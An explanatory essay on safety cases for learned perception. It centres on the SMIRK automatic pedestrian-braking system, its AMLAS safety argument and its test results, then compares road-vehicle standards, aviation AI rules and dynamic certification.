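Error bounds, proofs, backup channels and monitors each give an assessor one piece of evidence. In a safety case, the developer must combine such evidence into an argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Few safety cases for learned perception are public, so a Swedish group from industry and research institutes built a system, SMIRK, to publish one. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes the system, which brakes automatically for pedestrians in a driving simulator. The group released its code, its 185 gigabytes of images and the whole safety argument.

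### From a hazard to a set of images

SMIRK assists a human driver on country roads. Its radar looks for objects on a collision course. When one is less than four seconds from impact, a detection network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a second network checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data, and a few hand-written rules reject impossible results, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. If the detection passes these checks, SMIRK brakes as hard as it can. It operates at up to 70 km/h. A car at that speed travels 78 metres in four seconds, so most of SMIRK's requirements cover pedestrians up to 80 metres away.

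The operational design domain is deliberately narrow. It covers a single-lane asphalt road through open fields, in clear daylight with the sun overhead and no other traffic. At most one pedestrian is present, upright and either standing still or moving in a straight line at constant speed.

The team began with a hazard workshop, where they identified two dangers. SMIRK could miss a pedestrian, which would probably be fatal, though the driver could still brake. It could also brake for something that isn't a pedestrian, and the driver could do nothing about that. The team addressed both dangers with one system requirement: SMIRK must brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent.

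The "if" concerns missed pedestrians. The team turned it into a requirement that the network identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios once the radar reports less than four seconds to impact. No test can confirm that the network does this in all scenarios, so the team added numerical targets. Under one of them, the network may miss at most 7 per cent of pedestrians within 50 metres. A table links each target to requirements on the data. The 7 per cent target has only one, which is that the images must show every type of pedestrian found in the operational design domain.

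That list is short in a simulator. The simulator's catalogue supplied eight figures: one boy, one road worker and six adults in casual or business clothes. The team ran each figure through 616 scenarios with different speeds, angles and distances, and recorded ten images a second. They also compared the mix with Swedish accident statistics, in which children and teenagers account for 12 per cent of pedestrians killed by vehicles. The one boy makes up 12.5 per cent of the eight figures.

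The chain from hazard to data is therefore complete, and an assessor can follow every link. DO-178C requires the same kind of chain, but its chain ends in lines of code rather than a collection of images. Whether the collection is good enough remains a matter of judgement.

### How AMLAS organises the argument

The structure comes from AMLAS, a method that Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues developed at the University of York. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) describes its six stages: defining the scope, setting requirements for the learned component, managing data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage produces documents, 34 in all, and ends with a short argument in the form of a diagram. The diagram has a claim at the top, followed by the strategy for supporting it, narrower claims and the evidence. It also includes assumptions,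 so an assessor can see which points are accepted without further argument. One assumption in SMIRK's safety case is that the hazard workshop set the right requirements.

AMLAS's most useful requirement is that the data be split into three separate sets: one for development, one for the developers' own tests, and one for verification that has not influenced training. Borg's team put different figures in each. The network trained on three adults in casual and business clothes. A company that had no part in developing the network tested it on a woman in business clothes, the boy and the road worker, none of which appeared in the other sets. This is a harder test than holding back some images of familiar figures, and it rules out a good score that comes only from trying many networks on the same test set.

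AMLAS doesn't specify how accurate a network must be. It also applies only to networks that learn from labelled data before release, as *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) points out, so it doesn't cover a system that keeps learning on the road.

### What the tests found

The verification set contained 208,884 images. The table shows results for the detection network alone and with the second network, which the team calls a safety cage.

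| Requirement | Target | Detector alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians detected within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per 100 images within 80 m | At most 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The first row understates the detector's performance. Borg and colleagues divided the number of detected pedestrians by the number of images, some of which contain no pedestrian, so even a perfect detector would have scored 96.3 per cent. Counting only images with a pedestrian, the detector scores 99.9 per cent alone and 98.0 per cent with the cage. Estimated positions were never more than 13 centimetres out, against a limit of 50, and no image took longer than 52 milliseconds to process.

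Without the cage, the system fails the third requirement. The developers had set the detector's threshold to give 0.1 false detections per 100 images on their own data, where the only object other than a pedestrian was a cylinder. The rate doubled on the verification images, which included cubes and pyramids. The cage rejected every cube and pyramid. It is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it. It reconstructs unfamiliar things badly, so a large difference between the original and the copy marks an image as unfamiliar.

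The cage also rejected people. Within 50 metres, misses rose from 165 to 2,927, and the published counts for each pedestrian show that 2,546 of the 2,762 extra misses were images of the road worker. The set has about 29,000 images of him within that distance, so the complete system missed him in about 9 per cent of them. The target is 7 per cent, which the system meets only on average. Borg and colleagues checked the targets separately for the boy, who was hardest to detect at long range, but not for the worker. The cage probably rejected the worker, whose job puts him on the road, because his work clothes looked unlike anything in the training images. Ferreira and colleagues had warned against treating unfamiliar inputs as unsafe ones.

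The cage's memory could make this worse. Once the cage rejects an object, it keeps rejecting it whatever later images show, and SMIRK leaves the braking to the driver. One false rejection could therefore keep SMIRK from braking for the rest of the encounter. However, SMIRK braked in all four complete simulated runs with the worker.

Those runs were part of the final tests of the whole system. The team listed 2,430 combinations of pedestrian, position, speed and angle, and chose 25 that together cover every pair of values. SMIRK braked in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the two collisions, the pedestrian started 15 metres away, and the car slowed from 11 to 3.1 metres per second before hitting them. In the second, a pedestrian 20 metres away ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, and the car had slowed only to 15.99 when it hit them.

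Both collisions count as passes because the test required only that SMIRK start braking. The recorded delay was also zero in both, but the team measured it from the radar's alarm. Hard braking over most of those 20 metres would have slowed the car by far more than 0.01 metres a second, so either the alarm or the braking force must have come very late, though the delay figure can't show which.

### The weakest links

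Borg and colleagues took the 93 per cent target from a worked example in the AMLAS guidance, then checked that SMIRK could meet it and that the system performed well in simulation. They did not derive the target from the hazard, and nothing in the argument connects it to a tolerable number of deaths. A detector with a 7 per cent miss rate could miss every pedestrian in one image out of 14, which would hardly matter, or never detect one pedestrian out of 14, which would be a disaster.

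The requirement on five-image sequences is meant to separate these cases, and it is the one the complete system fails. The requirement allows two or more misses in 1 per cent of sequences, but the test protocol allowed 3 per cent. The system scored 2.3 per cent, and the verification report recorded a pass. The discrepancy may be a copying error rather than a decision, but two formal inspections and an independent test team did not catch it. Readers can find it because the whole safety case is public, while few outsiders could check a manufacturer's confidential one.

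The number of images also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. All the pedestrians in the verification set are images of three figures. If the question is how often the detector would fail on a new kind of person, the sample size is three. Even if it had handled all three perfectly, and they were a random sample of pedestrians, the 95 per cent upper limit on the share of people it handles badly would be

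1 − 0.05^(1/3) = 63 per cent.

A simulated scene contains only what someone adds to it, so the network has never had to distinguish a pedestrian from a signpost, a deer or a shadow. Borg and colleagues regard this as the main limit of synthetic data, and say there is no settled way to specify examples of things that are not pedestrians. They also gave all pedestrians the same radar signature and treated every other object as a simple sphere on radar. They acknowledge that more realistic signatures might have changed the results.

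The SMIRK team says firmly that nobody should use the system in a real vehicle. Somebody has to sign a real certification, but the team's industrial partners were reluctant to put their names to anything that might imply liability, and the team had to remove most of the record of who had contributed what.

### What the road standards add

SMIRK's hazard analysis followed a draft of ISO 21448, which became a full standard later in 2022. The standard covers the "safety of the intended functionality", which concerns hazards that arise when every part works as designed. In the Tempe crash, for example, Uber's radar, lidar and computer all worked, but the software could not predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk.

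Under ISO 21448, developers look for triggering conditions, such as glare or an unusual pedestrian, that could make a working system behave dangerously. They either accept the remaining risk or change the design, then test the system in the hazardous scenarios they know about. They also search for scenarios nobody has listed and estimate how likely the vehicle is to meet one, which is harder. The Good–Turing calculation for Waymo's failures addresses the same problem, but it needs a record of failures, which a new system doesn't have. The standard leaves developers to decide how to collect the evidence and how to argue that it is enough.

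ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies this approach and that of ISO 26262 to AI in road vehicles. ISO can issue a publicly available specification (PAS) faster than a full standard and revise it as practice develops. ISO/PAS 8800 covers much of the same material as AMLAS, including requirements for the learned component, the data life cycle and the assurance argument, and adds measures for use on the road. It doesn't set a minimum accuracy for detecting pedestrians either.

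UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, covers the safety case for vehicles that drive without human supervision. It lists many hazards and pitfalls, and the developer must address each one or explain why it doesn't apply. An independent assessor then checks the case. The developer must also choose measurements that would show, once the vehicle is in use, that a claim in the case is false. For example, a developer who claims that the car recognises closed lanes would count how often it enters one, which could expose a false claim long before anyone was hurt.

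The United Nations forum that harmonises vehicle rules takes a similar approach in its draft regulation on automated driving systems. A manufacturer would have to present a safety case, pass an audit of how it manages safety, test the vehicle on tracks and roads, and report on its performance in service. The audit addresses failings like Uber's lack of a safety division and a formal safety plan, which no perception test would have found.

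A developer could follow all of these documents and still choose a target the way SMIRK's team did. This freedom is partly deliberate, because a figure suited to an emergency brake would be wrong for a robotaxi. But the assessor then has to decide whether 93 per cent is enough, with little to compare it with.

### Aviation's unfinished rules

Aviation regulators are trying to be more specific. On 10 November 2025, EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, which set general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. Some of the early ideas came from a study of a landing camera that EASA did with Daedalean. EASA says the rules respond to the requirements of the European Union's AI Act and are meant to maintain aviation's current level of safety. Comments closed in March 2026, and in September the agency had not yet published its responses (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More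 AI in the Cockpit*). EASA plans a second proposal that would adapt the standards to particular areas of aviation.

Whether the rules cover a system depends on the person's role. EASA (2026) describes four levels of AI. At level 0, AI gathers or analyses information without any link to a decision. At level 1 it assists a person, and at level 2 it takes decisions or actions while a person oversees it. At level 3 it operates with little or no human intervention in real time. The November proposal covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. It would therefore cover a camera that shows a pilot where the runway is, but not one that lands an aircraft with nobody watching.

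The agency began to address that case on 3 June 2026, in the proposed third issue of its concept paper on AI. EASA (2026) says the paper extends its guidance to level 3, where the human may be remote or absent, to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, and to symbolic AI, which reasons with explicit rules. The paper is a consultation draft, with comments due by 12 August, so applicants can't yet rely on it as a settled way to gain approval.

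The most important idea for perception is that a model's behaviour cannot be separated from the data and learning process behind it. EASA suggests that authorities ask how the developer selected and labelled the data, whether the tests cover abnormal conditions and rare cases, and how anyone will notice if performance declines in service. It also wants the effort to match the risk, and warns that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. SMIRK would do well on data selection and labelling but poorly on rare cases, since its scenarios contain hardly any.

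The detailed engineering guidance is meant to come from ED-324/ARP6983, a standard that SAE International and EUROCAE are preparing. When they opened a draft for comment in August 2025, they expected to publish the standard in June 2026, but it isn't out yet. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. Worked use cases and an analysis of reinforcement learning are due in June 2027. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) calls the standard the first international one of its kind, so developers have no earlier one to use in the meantime.

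In the United States, the FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance distinguishes "learned" AI, which engineers train and then freeze, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. A frozen network can go through something like the existing process because the version that flies is the one the assessors examined. The FAA plans to start with low-risk uses, gain experience and rely on industry standards where it can, so the delay to ED-324/ARP6983 affects the United States too.

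### Approving a use in a context

All these schemes still end in a single decision to approve the system. *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues, 2022) instead proposes approving specific uses in specific contexts. An authority might approve a drone for delivering parcels in suburbs but not in city centres. It would then add, narrow or withdraw approvals as evidence came in.

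Testing has three stages, and a system can move back to an earlier one. Early-phase testing takes place in the laboratory, while the design is still cheap to change, and partly uses mathematical models of a system that may not exist yet. In transitional testing, engineers take the system into the real world under close control and look for conditions in which it fails. Confirmatory testing is ordinary use within the approved pairs, under heavy monitoring that the authority relaxes as confidence grows. Bakirtzis and colleagues compare this with how the US Food and Drug Administration approves a drug for limited uses first and broader ones later, though they don't suggest copying the procedure.

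Their example is a drone that must land on the spot whenever it loses its radio link, and might come down on a delivery robot. The designers don't know how often the link will fail, so they leave that probability in the model as a symbol, p. A much simpler version than theirs shows why this helps. Suppose the drone makes ten moves, loses its link with probability p on each, and has a 2 per cent chance of finding the robot underneath when it does. The probability of hitting the robot is then

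1 − (1 − 0.02p)¹⁰.

For p = 0.15, this is 3.0 per cent, and for p = 0.4 it is 7.7 per cent. An authority that tolerates 3 per cent can approve the drone wherever measurements show that p is at most 0.15. If the suburbs meet that limit and the city doesn't, the operator can fit a better radio, put up more masts or stay out of the city.

In the full model, Bakirtzis and colleagues first assumed that the drone loses and regains its link with equal probability, and found that it would complete its delivery safely at least 93 per cent of the time. They then changed the context so that the drone could land on flat roofs. This allowed a flight plan that succeeded however bad the link was, so they no longer needed to measure p, but the plan involved long waits for the robot to move.

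Perception would need the same treatment, with an error rate in place of p. In the TaxiNet results from Watson and colleagues' model, the aircraft failed far more often on dark taxiways than on bright ones. A single approval has to cover both conditions or neither, but separate pairs could let an authority approve taxiing by day while developers improved performance in the dark.

### A fixed standard, revisable approval or recall

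The best argument for a fixed standard is that it protects people before they are exposed to the system. Unlike participants in a drug trial, a pedestrian crossing the road during confirmatory testing has not agreed to the risk. A fixed target is also hard to relax. SMIRK's limit on repeated misses rose from 1 to 3 per cent between the requirement and the test, even though it was a research project with no product to sell. A company with a launch date and an authority that has already granted 20 approvals would both face far more pressure to relax a target. And when one failure can kill everyone on an aircraft, waiting for failures in service is a terrible way to learn whether the system is safe.

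Nobody has yet managed to write the content that a fixed standard for perception needs. The committee behind ED-324/ARP6983 has been working for seven years. A standard with requirements that are too weak would give false assurance, while requiring proof of a very low death rate before launch would keep every robotaxi off the road.

The strongest argument for relying on recalls is the harm that waiting for proof would cause. American car makers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator steps in when a defect appears. This system let Waymo start driving long before it had enough miles to prove anything about deaths. By Waymo's own comparison, human drivers would have had about 840 more injury crashes over the distance its cars have driven. Driving in real traffic also exposes faults that nobody thought to test for, and a company can correct the software of a whole fleet within days.

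But a recall begins only after something has gone wrong, and until then every car in the fleet has the fault. The repair may also fail, as Waymo's repeated trouble with closed lanes showed. Recalls work well for faults that cause many harmless incidents before a serious one, provided that someone counts the incidents, but they do little about a fault whose first sign is a death.

Dynamic certification handles ignorance about particular conditions better than either alternative, because the authority can approve operation in the conditions the evidence covers and refuse the rest. California did something similar when it barred Waymo from freeways but let its city service continue. But the state acted after cars had entered closed lanes. Under dynamic certification, Waymo would have needed evidence about such lanes before driving on freeways.

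It would also be expensive. Every pair needs its own evidence, and the 3/n rule applies to each one separately, unless the developer can show that results carry over from one context to another. Many decisions also mean more wrong ones. Suppose a system is slightly too dangerous in each of 20 contexts, and the test for each has a 5 per cent chance of passing it anyway. The chance that the authority wrongly approves at least one is

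1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64 per cent.

The authority would need stricter tests, and therefore more data, as the number of pairs grew. It would also have to reconsider its approvals whenever the software changed, which for a robotaxi can be every few weeks. Bakirtzis and colleagues argue that their models can stay manageable because they need to cover only the behaviour that leads to harm. Their demonstration has one drone, one robot and two unknown probabilities, so it provides little evidence about the workload for city traffic.

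The proposal is most convincing if the target stays fixed and only the approved contexts change. An authority would set the tolerable rate of missed pedestrians before seeing any results, apply it to each context, and reserve product recalls for problems it had overlooked. SMIRK would then have failed on road workers, and its developers could have retrained it on more kinds of clothing or asked for approval only on roads without roadworks. The second option would take less work, but people in work clothes also walk along country roads where there are no roadworks.
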